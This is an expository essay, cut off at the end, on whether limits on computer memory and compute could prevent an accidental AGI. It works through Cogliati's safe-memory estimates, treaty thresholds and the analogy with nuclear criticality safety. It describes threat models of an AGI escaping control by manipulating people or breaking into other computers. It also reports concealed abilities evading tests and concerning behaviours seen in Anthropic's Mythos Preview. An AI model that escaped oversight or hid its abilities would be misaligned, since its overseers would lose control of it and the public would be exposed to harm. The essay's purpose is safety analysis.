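# Compute Limits as a Safeguard Against Accidental AGI

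## Compute limits and the idea of an accidental AGI

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. The most capable systems need a lot of it, and expensive chips that few companies make, so researchers and governments have come to see compute as something they could measure and limit. One argument for a limit is that, if set low enough, it would prevent developers from accidentally creating an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do. Some researchers fear that a developer could create one by accident and then be unable to control it.

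A cap low enough to rule out an accidental AGI may have to be extremely low. Cogliati (2025), in *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?*, estimated that a computer with 64 KiB of storage, the memory of a Commodore 64, is definitely too small for an AGI that could escape control, and that one with 2 MiB is very likely too small. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a MiB is 1,024 KiB.) The caps proposed for laws and treaties are far higher. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would leave chip clusters with up to 1,280 GB of memory unmonitored, about twenty million times Cogliati's 64 KiB. No proof of safety covers a cap that high, which raises the question of whether it is worth having.

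### Measuring compute

AI models do most of their arithmetic in a number format called floating point. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total amount of calculation is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Speed multiplied by time gives the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week of continuous work.

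At this scale people count in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10²⁴, or a hundred times as much.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for playing computer games, serves here as the everyday machine. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, puts its speed at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The example of an AI cluster is a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The table compares both with the home computer that Cogliati would still allow, and its last column shows how long each would need for 10²⁶ FLOP. That amount is a reasonable benchmark for late 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released this year with less.

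| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory | FLOP in a day | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer under Cogliati's proposal | 10⁷ | 512 KiB | 8.6 × 10¹¹ | about 300 billion years |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 24 GB | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 38,000 years |
| Data centre with 100,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 8 million GB | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | about 12 days |

These times assume that every chip runs at full speed. In real training runs, chips reach perhaps half of that, but a factor of two is small compared with the six orders of magnitude between the gaming card and the data centre.

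Cogliati's safe levels are figures for storage rather than speed because a machine with too little storage to hold the program and its data can never run it, while a slow machine only takes longer.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. Running compute, also called inference, is the calculation needed to use the finished model. Hardware that is far too slow to train a model can be good enough to run it. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts to fix its behaviour) and its training text has 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, or 6 × 10²⁴ in all, which would take a single gaming card about 2,300 years. Running the model takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹¹, which the card can do in under three milliseconds. The obstacle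 to running it is memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model fills 200 GB and the card holds 24 GB, so the owner would need nine cards.

### What makes an AGI accidental

An independent AGI is a general AI that gains the ability to act and keep itself going outside human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the related term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems come to operate outside human control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In August 2026, it assessed that AI systems were not yet capable enough for this, but that evidence of abilities that undermine control was growing.

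An independent AGI is accidental if its makers did not intend to produce it, or did not expect to. The second condition matters more, because several leading companies say openly that they want to build AI that surpasses people at every mental task, so a purely unintended AGI would be odd. These companies could still be surprised by which training run produces AGI, or by its ability to escape their control.

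A model's abilities can surprise its developers because they choose the data, the size and the training method, but the abilities emerge from training and no engineer writes them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI by its abilities, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. A developer can therefore pass the dangerous level of ability and find out only afterwards, or not at all.

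Developers can still partly predict how capable a model will be. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and a model's "loss" measures how well it predicts text at the end of that stage. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But this loss does not reflect what models learn in the later stage, reinforcement learning, which includes writing code and solving science problems. Developers also can't tell from a forecast of general strength which particular skills a model will have.

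Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example of training that produced a dangerous ability nobody aimed at. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that proved "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Although the skill was unplanned, it may not have been unexpected. A full accident would also require that nobody notice the ability in time, and Anthropic found this one before any general release.

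An accidental AGI could happen because finished models are getting harder to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report this difficulty for the abilities that matter to AI research. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before using it more widely as an agent inside the company. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviours still emerged only later, during monitored internal use.

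The fullest account of this kind of accident is an older one, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They call an AI "prepotent" if its effect on the world would be both transformative and unstoppable, and they name the risk of failing to notice this "unrecognized prepotence". Developers may release a system that is already prepotent because they never checked or their check failed. Or the system may be harmless at release and become prepotent later, in a way that surprises them. Critch and Krueger suggest that such a system would also have the wrong goals, because its developers based their safety work on a false idea of what it could do. They also warn that a selection process might favour systems whose behaviour conceals their abilities, in which case even an honest and careful test could fail to detect those abilities.

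Accidental AGI differs from both deliberate construction and misuse. Critch and Krueger's examples of deliberate construction include people indifferent to human survival, and a military or terrorist group that hopes to threaten its enemies with an AI it wrongly thinks it can control. In misuse, a person directs the AI, which stays a tool. *The AI risk repository* (2024) gives the example of someone who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise puts loss of control under malfunctions and cyberattacks under malicious use.

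One case falls between these. A team may know that its model is dangerous and release it by mistake, which Critch and Krueger compare to a meltdown at a nuclear power plant. Under the definition used here, that is an accident of containment, because the team built the AI it expected to build. A compute cap that stopped the team from training the model would still have prevented the accident.

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI could become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or through self-modification). Yampolskiy concluded that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, since its designer can build in every other fault as well. He may be right, and this limits how much protection a compute cap can offer, because someone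 who wants a dangerous AI will look for a way around the cap, while a law-abiding developer who is merely wrong about a model will stay under it.

### Caps, triggers and two kinds of control

A cap is a limit on compute that nobody may exceed. A trigger threshold is a level above which duties such as reporting or testing begin, while training remains legal. Writers use "threshold" for both, which causes a lot of confusion. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a trigger, and so does the European Union's AI Act. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues has a Strict Threshold, which is a cap, and a lower Monitored Threshold, which is a stricter kind of trigger. Inspectors must approve any training run above the Monitored Threshold and can refuse.

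Heim and Koessler defend compute only as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine more closely. They think later decisions should depend mostly on the results of that examination. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because it correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and each of these correlations is loose.

Examining models after training seems sensible for many risks, but it fits accidental AGI less well because a model must exist before anyone can examine it. If the danger begins during training or as soon as it ends, a later test may come too late. This is the best reason to let a measure as rough as compute ban training runs outright, even though the cap will stop some harmless models and may let a harmful one through. *The Closing Window* (2026) states two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must need large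 clusters that governments can monitor, and the models that people can train below the threshold must stay harmless. Nobody can prove that the second condition holds for a cap at the levels now under discussion.

A compute cap can limit total computation or hardware speed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of capping hardware at 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, enough for someone to own five H100s or sixteen A100s. A speed cap also loosely limits the total, since hardware at that level running continuously at full speed for a year performs about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Some of the newest proposals use measures other than compute. Kaplan discusses a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that each lab commit to limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in its ability to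 understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Safety engineers distinguish engineering controls, which change the equipment, from administrative controls, which are rules about how people may use it. A saw might have both, with a guard over the blade as the engineering control and a rule that only trained staff may use it as the administrative one. For AI, a limit on hardware is an engineering control, and a limit on which programs people may run is administrative.

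Under Cogliati's proposal, anyone could own a 512 KiB home computer. Machines with up to 1 GiB of memory and a speed of 10⁹ FLOP/s would go only to people with a licence that restricts what they run and excludes AI research. Cogliati says that the home computer could not host an independent AGI, and makes the weaker claim that an AGI would be hard to create by accident on the licensed machine.

A rule against dangerous programs works only if someone can identify them in advance, and an accident happens when nobody has. A hardware limit doesn't require that knowledge, but it also takes powerful machines away from people who would have used them harmlessly. Some designs try to avoid both problems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could enforce a limit on training compute, block particularly risky kinds of model above a low limit, or stop a training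 run once the model scores too high on an automatic test.

### Where the question comes from

Joshua Cogliati came to the subject from nuclear safety, where people use a field called criticality safety to work out how much uranium they can bring together without starting a chain reaction. In 2023 he pointed out that there is no equivalent for computers, and asked for a science for determining whether an AGI could take off on a machine, given its design, speed, memory and running time. Even a partial answer that covered only some machines would help.

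Cogliati's February 2025 post takes the simulation of a whole human brain as an upper bound on what an AGI needs, at around 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and a petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) of memory. The minimum memory for an AGI could fall anywhere between the 64 KiB at the low end and that petabyte, a range of about ten orders of magnitude.

The post then lists what people could do about it. They could use only very weak computers, about as powerful as a mid-range machine from 1985, or they could let AGI take control. They could "hope that AGI really requires very powerful computers", ban those, and still allow machines well above the level that is surely safe. They could also hope for rescue by space aliens or divine intervention. The last entry is a row of question marks. Cogliati does not claim to know the right answer, but would gladly trade a present-day computer for a 512 KB one in a world free of such risks.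 A friend with no background in computer science also chose the 1985-level computers when asked.

Treaty drafters have in effect taken the third option, which can fairly be called a hope. A proof of safety has to concern the ultimate minimum, the least hardware on which an AGI could run or be trained with the best possible software. A higher cap relies on the present minimum, the least hardware that would be enough with the methods available at the time.

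In a later post, *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati suggests that limits like those of Scher and colleagues seem meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, more than AGI. Scher and colleagues do name superintelligence as their main target, though they also want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. The post also notes that Cogliati, Byrnes and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have each estimated that a high-end personal computer, or something weaker, could probably run an AGI already. If they are right, ordinary shops would still sell hardware that could run an accidental AGI even if everyone obeyed such a treaty.

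## What it would take to prove a computer safe

Shops may already sell computers that could run an AGI, so a computer that certainly could not run one would have to be weaker. To ask how much weaker, Cogliati proposed the function AGIT(architecture, time, FLOP/s, memory) in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, his 2023 post calling for a science of such limits. The function is true if an AGI could take off on a computer with those resources, and false otherwise.

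Cogliati suspects that nobody can work out the function for every computer, but he offers two estimates. The function is very probably false for a machine like the Commodore 64, with 25,000 FLOP/s and 64 KiB of memory, no matter how long it runs. It is probably true for one of the ten fastest supercomputers of 2023, with 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 1,000 TiB of memory, running for a year. The supercomputer is 2.4 trillion times faster and has about 17 billion times the memory. Cogliati says this safety margin might seem excessive, but he does not know how to reduce it.

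Because the estimate for the small machine sets no time limit, a proof has to rely on the machine's limited memory, not its speed. The proof also has to assume an ordinary processor, since, as Cogliati notes, a chip with a whole language model built into its circuits could do a lot with 64 KiB. A proof that one ordinary machine is safe also covers every machine of the same design with less memory, because removing memory never adds an ability.

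The proof must also cover every program anyone could run, including those nobody has thought of yet. Cogliati illustrates this with a story in which astronomers find a damaged alien probe. It carries instructions for building a series of computers, from a mechanical calculator to a supercomputer, and programs to run on them. Nobody knows what the programs do, so people have to decide how powerful a computer they dare run them on. Limiting the programs' length would not protect people. Cogliati guesses that 64 KiB of code is more than enough to train and run a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and to simulate classical physics. He thinks a program of that length could come close to AGI on a large enough computer.

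### Why finite memory helps, and how little

Two theorems seem to rule out any proof of this kind. Alan Turing showed that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a method existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what the method predicts. Rice's theorem extends the result to any non-trivial property of what programs compute, which would include being dangerous. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that strict containment of a superintelligence is infeasible. The paper assumes that a superintelligence would include every program that a universal Turing machine can run.

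Real computers have finite memory, unlike Turing machines, which have an endless tape. Cogliati points out that some things are therefore provable about real computers that would not be provable about Turing machines. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it runs without outside input, then after at most 2ⁿ steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. In principle, running it for that many steps would show whether it ever stops.

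Checking every possible state of even a small computer would take too long. The Commodore 64 has 524,288 bits of memory, which allows about 10¹⁵⁷⁸²⁶ states. A checker that had gone through 10²⁰ states per second since the beginning of the universe, roughly one for every operation of a data centre with 100,000 H100s, would by now have covered only the states of a machine with less than 16 bytes of memory.

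Cleverer checking doesn't remove the difficulty in general. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that a time limit makes every rule about a program's behaviour checkable, but that any checker which is always right must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs. Similarly, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) shows that the problem is decidable for a single finite system but intractable in the worst case. It also shows that no procedure can confirm every safety property that holds across finite systems of all sizes. That result matters less for a cap, which fixes a single size.

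A proof would also require a mathematical definition of "could take off into an AGI," which does not yet exist. Whether a program escapes depends partly on the people who read its output and on what the machine is connected to. The question becomes decidable only when someone replaces it with an exact condition on what the machine receives and sends out.

### The Commodore 64 argument

A proof need not check every state individually. We can know, without testing every program, that 64 KiB of memory cannot hold 65 KiB of random data. Cogliati uses the same approach, which is to find something an escaping AGI would need and then show that it does not fit.

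Cogliati can think of three basic ways for an AGI to escape: manipulating people, the physical environment or other computers. He reasons that manipulating people probably requires some fluency in language. Manipulating the environment requires some knowledge of it and some ability to simulate it. Breaking into other computers gives the AGI more resources, which it can then use on people or the environment. One way to prove a computer safe would therefore be to show that it has room for neither fluent language nor a good enough simulation.

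He starts with vocabulary. A person typically knows about 20,000 words. A list of 10,000 English words that he cites takes up 75,880 bytes, more than the Commodore 64's 65,536 bytes of memory. At the same average length, 20,000 words would need about 152,000 bytes for the spelling alone. Language programs often store the meaning of a word as a vector, a row of perhaps 100 numbers. Even at one byte per number, 64 KiB would hold only 655 of these vectors and 512 KiB would hold 5,242, leaving no room for the program.

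Cogliati then considers simulating a small cube of matter with ten particles along each side, or 1,000 particles in total. He allows each particle three vectors of three four-byte numbers, so a particle takes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 bytes. Storing the cube at the beginning and end of a time step takes 1,000 × 36 × 2 = 72,000 bytes, which is 6,464 more than the machine has.

The sums are right, but each covers only one way to do the job. A program that overwrites the old state needs 36,000 bytes for the same cube, which fits. A cube with nine particles along each side also fits, even with both states stored. More importantly, most useful simulations don't track individual particles. A thrown ball's position and velocity, for example, take six numbers, or 24 bytes. Cogliati is right that plenty of simulations would not fit even in 512 KiB, but this doesn't show that every useful one is too big.

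The vocabulary calculation has a similar weakness, which Cogliati partly acknowledges when he writes that the words would not fit "without compression". The list of 20,000 words would have to be compressed to about 43 percent of its size to fit, which ordinary compression software often achieves with English text. A program can also work without a word list.

### How small a language program can be

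Hobbyists have built small language models for old computers. HarryR's *Z80-μLM* presents a chatbot for computers with 64 KB of memory and a Z80, a processor from 1976. The whole program takes about 40 KB. It writes one character at a time, so it stores no vocabulary, and it stores each weight in two bits. Its replies are a word or two long, such as "MAYBE". It reads a message by sorting groups of three letters into 128 buckets, so it cannot tell "hello there" from "there hello". HarryR says it is nothing approaching general intelligence. In *Soul Player C64*, adunk (2026) linked to a transformer with 25,000 parameters that runs on a Commodore 64 itself and is described as producing "broken sentences".

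Both programs support Cogliati's conclusion about 64 KiB better than his own calculations do, because their programmers tried hard to produce language with so little memory and got almost none. But these are only two attempts, and a proof would have to cover the best possible program.

The ability to write simple English appears in somewhat larger models. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether small models write badly because language is hard or because their training text covers too much. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, built around some 1,500 basic words, and trained small models on the result. GPT-4 then graded how well each model finished a story it was given. A model with 1 million parameters could barely continue a story sensibly and got every factual question wrong. One with 2.5 million sometimes wrote a reasonable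 ending, and models ten times larger did so consistently. On some prompts these models did better than GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

At four bits per parameter, the weights of the 1-million-parameter model would take 500,000 bytes, just under 512 KiB, and those of the 2.5-million-parameter model would take 1.25 million bytes, well under 2 MiB. The running program would need some more memory. *ESP32 Markov Mixer, 973k parameters* is a finished model of about this size and takes up 1,075,652 bytes, including its vocabulary. It can write "Bob was a little fish who was very happy," but when the developers asked it for the capital of France, it replied that a little boy's mother and father were glad.

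Cogliati thinks it should be possible to prove that a 512 KiB computer cannot use human language fluently. He cites SHRDLU, an early program that could discuss a set of toy blocks. It knew fewer than 500 words and used between 100,000 and 140,000 36-bit units of memory. He says it would fit in 512 KiB, but at the upper figure it needs about 630,000 bytes and would not fit. SHRDLU shows what one team managed decades ago, and the newer models show that training can get more out of the same space. If fluency means having an adult's vocabulary, Cogliati may well be right about 512 KiB. If it means producing grammatical sentences about simple things, the limit with current methods is somewhere around a megabyte and could fall further.

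This affects the higher of his two safe levels. A machine with 2 MiB can already write simple English, so a lack of language can't be what makes it safe. It may still be safe because a model trained only on children's stories can't manipulate anyone. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found useful language in models of 8 to 30 million parameters, but the small model writes only the first four to eight words of a reply and a much larger one finishes it.

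### Does escape need fluent language?

An AGI might not need to be fluent to influence people. A threat or an offer of money can be one sentence long, and 64 KiB can hold roughly 10,000 words of ready-made text. But ready-made text can't answer an unexpected question, and whoever wrote it did the thinking. Cogliati's premise seems to rely on the idea that outwitting people takes a lot of knowledge, and he uses fluent language as a stand-in for that knowledge.

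A stricter version of the argument would directly count what an AGI must know. Suppose someone showed that any independent AGI must know the answers to 600,000 yes-or-no questions, and that no answer helps to work out any other. Then no such AGI could run on an isolated Commodore 64, because its memory has only 524,288 bits. This proof would hold for every possible program and compression method. But nobody knows how much an AGI has to know, or how much of that knowledge follows from a few general principles, so the real number of questions is unknown.

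Computer viruses are a more direct problem for the argument. They have been taking over other people's machines for decades, many of them are tiny, and they need neither fluent language nor a simulation of the world. They show that a program can spread beyond anyone's control without the two abilities that Cogliati's calculations rule out, although a virus is not an AGI and so doesn't refute his conclusion about the Commodore 64. And if 64 KiB of code is enough to train a transformer, a small machine connected to a data centre could send it a program that becomes dangerous there.

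Cogliati's confident claim is therefore about Commodore 64s with no network connection. He would even consider a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, in case a program found a way to use the circuits as a transmitter. His 2025 proposal is also for stand-alone home computers, although he thinks one 1,200-bit-per-second modem could probably be allowed after more research. A connection that slow would limit how well machines could work together, but a program could still use it to send a copy of an entire 64 KiB memory in a little over seven minutes.

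### Counting the storage

Disks can also add to a computer's memory. Cogliati treats a floppy or hard disk under the computer's control as slow extra memory, while a cassette that a person has to start and stop hardly changes his analysis. For his 512 KiB home computer, he counts the built-in memory plus two 720 KiB floppy disks. The total is 1,952 KiB, just under his limit of 2 MiB (2,048 KiB).

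That sum counts only storage that the computer can rewrite. Cogliati regards write-once discs as safer than rewritable ones of equal size, and he thinks his home computer could probably have a drive for small recordable CDs, again subject to research. This looks like a mistake for language models, because their weights don't change while they run. *te-comp* (2026) describes software that runs an 8.3-million-parameter TinyStories model on a $25 chip made for cars, at about one token per second. The chip has 512 KB of working memory, the same as Cogliati's home computer, and the model uses less than half of it. The weights and code take up 3.62 MB of flash storage, which the chip only has to read. A small CD holds many times more than that. If the limit is meant to keep knowledge out of the machine, it has to count read-only storage as well.

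The argument for the Commodore 64 therefore mixes several kinds of support:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A machine cannot hold more information than its storage has room for | Proof |
| The word list and the two-state simulation exceed 64 KiB | Arithmetic |
| No compressed or cleverer version would fit | Judgment, with some evidence from tiny language models |
| An independent AGI needs fluent language or a useful simulation | Judgment |
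| The machine gets no help from other storage or computers | A condition that people would have to enforce |

Cogliati calls the calculations behind his 2025 figures back-of-the-envelope and asks readers to report mistakes. He uses the word "definitely" for the 64 KiB figure, which is too strong if he means proof. As a statement of confidence about an isolated machine, it is easy to agree with, because the known programs of that size can barely produce a complete sentence. He claims only "very likely" for the 2 MiB figure, which depends much more on judgment about what an AGI would have to know.

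### What nuclear engineers have that AI researchers lack

Criticality safety, the field that gave Cogliati the idea, produces limits that people can trust. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If the material loses neutrons faster than fission produces them, the chain reaction dies out, and engineers call the arrangement subcritical. Whether it stays subcritical depends on the material's mass and shape, what surrounds it, and how close it is to other pieces. Two pieces that are each safe alone can be critical together, and the same problem may arise when computers are joined in a network.

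Engineers calculate the balance of neutrons with computer models and choose pessimistic assumptions where they are unsure. They also commonly require that an accident be impossible unless at least two unlikely, independent things go wrong, such as a storage room flooding and someone rearranging its contents. They use this analysis to set the limits on mass and equipment.

The calculations are trustworthy because physicists checked them against experiments. For nearly 30 years, Hugh Paxton led a group at Los Alamos that built and measured critical assemblies. This work can be done fairly safely because an assembly's neutron count climbs as it approaches the critical point, so the experimenters can stop before they reach it. Accidents have still happened, including about 60 outside reactors and planned tests. One at Los Alamos in 1958 killed an operator, Cecil Kelley, within 35 hours. These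 accidents killed or injured people nearby, and everyone else could learn from them.

AI research has no measure equivalent to the neutron balance. Developers can measure loss and test scores, but nobody knows the value of either at which a system could escape. The direct experiment would be to give programs more and more computing power until one escaped. Cogliati calls creating an AGI and watching it take off "rather dangerous", and unlike a criticality accident, the experiment might leave nobody able to use the result.

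Even a successful experiment would answer only part of the question. Physics fixes the critical mass of a given arrangement of uranium, and no new idea can lower it. In a reply under *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, the writer, apparently Cogliati, takes a similar view of the least hardware that could run an ethical AGI, meaning one able to avoid harming others. He considers that minimum a physical constant, the same for any technology, but concedes that determining it may be impossible. It is hard to determine, as is the minimum for an AGI of any kind, because an experiment can only test programs that someone has written. If one of them becomes an AGI on a certain machine, the minimum is no higher than that machine's computing power, but if none does, a better program might still have succeeded.

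### Safer experiments

Cogliati suggests experiments that would not involve building an AGI. One is to measure how little memory and speed a program needs to play chess or Go at expert level. This would show how much good programming can reduce the hardware needed for one difficult skill, and so how wide a margin to leave for skills that nobody has optimised yet. The experiment has the drawback just described, since the smallest chess program anyone has written may not be the smallest possible.

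The other suggestion uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state step by step according to fixed rules. Some can contain a universal computer constructor, a pattern that can run any program and build a copy of itself. Edgar Codd's automaton, which has eight possible states per cell, needs 94,794 cells for this. At three bits per cell, that is about 36,000 bytes, which would fit in a Commodore 64. Cogliati says a size this low does not prove much about safety.

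He is more interested in how much computing power a program would need to invent such a pattern for itself. The experimenters would give the program the rules of an unfamiliar automaton only when it starts, and it would have to design a working constructor. People fear that an AGI would learn how a new environment works and find a way to reproduce there, and this task is a fair small-scale version of that. The grid exists only inside a computer, so success would do no harm. It is unclear how the result would carry over to the physical world, because real environments don't come with a complete list of rules.

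Experience can also support the weaker claim that a computer is probably safe. Cogliati makes this claim about the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1975 with 8 MiB of memory and 160 million FLOP/s. People have had that machine for about half a century, and desktop computers caught up with it in the late 1990s, so almost any programmer who wanted that much power has had it. None of them has produced an AGI. This is some evidence about the present minimum, which depends on what people stumble on with the methods they know, but it is little evidence about the best possible program. Cogliati also mentions survivorship bias, since nobody would be around to discuss the matter if such an accident had killed everyone.

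### Proving that a powerful system behaves well

"Provably safe" has a different meaning in a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. There the proof is about a particular AI, and the computer it runs on can be as powerful as anyone likes. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want advanced AI to write software together with a formal proof that the software meets stated requirements. Finding such a proof may take great intelligence, but a short, simple program can check it, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it. They also propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a valid proof.

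*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least that the chance of a violation is below some bound. For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would cover the generators and lines, and the specification might forbid overloads and blackouts. ARIA, a British government research agency, based its Safeguarded AI programme on this design. Both papers propose research, and neither contains a proof that a general-purpose AI is safe.

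Some objections come from theorems about programs with unlimited memory. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether it will ever open a safe. One program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if the conjecture is true. More generally, no finite rulebook with checkable evidence can approve every harmless program and no others. But the gatekeeper can refuse any program that comes without a proof, as the guaranteed-safe approach does. Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs also suggest that the difficulty comes mostly from programs designed to cause it.

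Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AGI would change itself. He proves that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification, and concludes that lasting certificates are possible only for narrow AI that has stopped developing. The theorem rules out a method that works for every system. It doesn't prevent developers from building a system that must prove each change safe before making it, though such a system might have to reject many useful changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but he thinks containment methods like this sacrifice something, such as generality or speed.

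The world model is probably the harder problem. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of things like human biology detailed enough to prove an AI's actions harmless. The same problem arises on a much smaller scale. Pérez-Acle's rule for keeping a secret compares what a program publishes but ignores the timing, so a program could satisfy the rule and still reveal the secret by pausing before it answers. The proof would be correct but wouldn't rule out this leak, because its model doesn't include time.

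A safety proof for one system doesn't cover a different system that another developer trains on the same kind of hardware, and a developer who doesn't expect to produce an AGI has little reason to seek a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would solve this problem by refusing to run any program without a proof, but at present that would block nearly all the software people use.

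## How much computing an AGI might need

Nobody has a safety proof for any computer that people would now want to use, so anyone who proposes a higher cap has to estimate how much computing an AGI needs. Published estimates range from a processor sold in 1982 to several thousand gaming cards. They differ partly because people disagree about brains and software, and partly because people are answering different questions.

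The ultimate minimum, which assumes the best possible software, never changes. The present minimum falls as methods improve, but it cannot fall below the ultimate one. A reader commenting on *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* objected that Cogliati treats the minimum as constant, arguing that the hardware needed for an ethical AGI shrinks rapidly over time. Cogliati is right about the ultimate minimum, and the reader is right about the present one.

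Running an AGI also takes a different amount of compute from creating the first one. Cogliati blurred the two in *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* (2026), where he recommends that readers try a language model on their own PC. He says almost any PC from the past decade with 4 GiB of memory can run one that usually seems at least as smart as a fifth grader, which he takes as a sign that computers capable of AGI are everywhere. After a reader messaged him privately, he added that training such a model is impossible on cheaper PCs and would probably take a decade or so on a good one. His estimate sounds about right, since training a model with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text needs 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take a gaming card between four and five years at full speed and about nine at half speed.

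### The lowest estimates

The lowest estimates come from a late 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Ngo asked how much better AI could get on existing hardware if people improved only the algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably write a program that thinks as well and as fast as a person on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. Ngo narrowed the question to about a decade of human research. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually levelled off at AGI on a home computer from 1995, but he didn't know whether getting close to that would take a hundred years or a thousand.

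Yudkowsky's estimate is for the least computing power an AGI could ever need, while the question is about the near future. Cogliati later cites it simply as an estimate that a 1995 home computer can run an AGI, and gives it as one reason to think that people already own computers far more powerful than an AGI needs. If Yudkowsky is right, people do own such computers, but the program that would make an AGI run on them might be centuries away.

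Yudkowsky gave no calculation, and Byrnes could not find one elsewhere. Byrnes mentions another reader's objection that seeing in real time takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every video frame, which is too much for a 286. A modest video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames per second has 9.2 million pixels a second, and a typical 286 had only about that many clock cycles per second. The objection works against a program that matches everything a person can do, but less well against an independent AGI, which might get by on text. Byrnes himself doubts that a 286 has enough memory, because it can address at most 16 MB and he suspects that the world is too complicated for anyone to get by on 16 MB of knowledge.

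Some evidence suggests that good software can need very little hardware. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, has pointed out that a program can play chess far better than any person with much less computing than an insect's brain. Byrnes did a rough check and thinks a network with under 50 million parameters is enough for superhuman chess, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind as smart as a crow, but designed for science, could do science better than people. But chess has a small board and fixed rules, and nobody knows how much of that reduction in computing would carry over to science.

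### One gaming computer

Byrnes gives the most detailed argument for a low number. He asks how much compute it would take, three years after the method for building AGI became widely known, to run one that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate falls somewhere between the two minimums, since it assumes a discovery nobody had made but only a few years of improving on it. In January 2023 he gave a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC of the time, with an RTX 4090, could run such an AGI at human speed. He gave an 85 percent chance that a high-end gaming PC of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

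His starting point is the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation is sufficient. Nerve cells communicate by sending electrical spikes across synapses. Byrnes takes 10¹⁴ synapses, each passing between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, and allows one FLOP for each spike that crosses a synapse:

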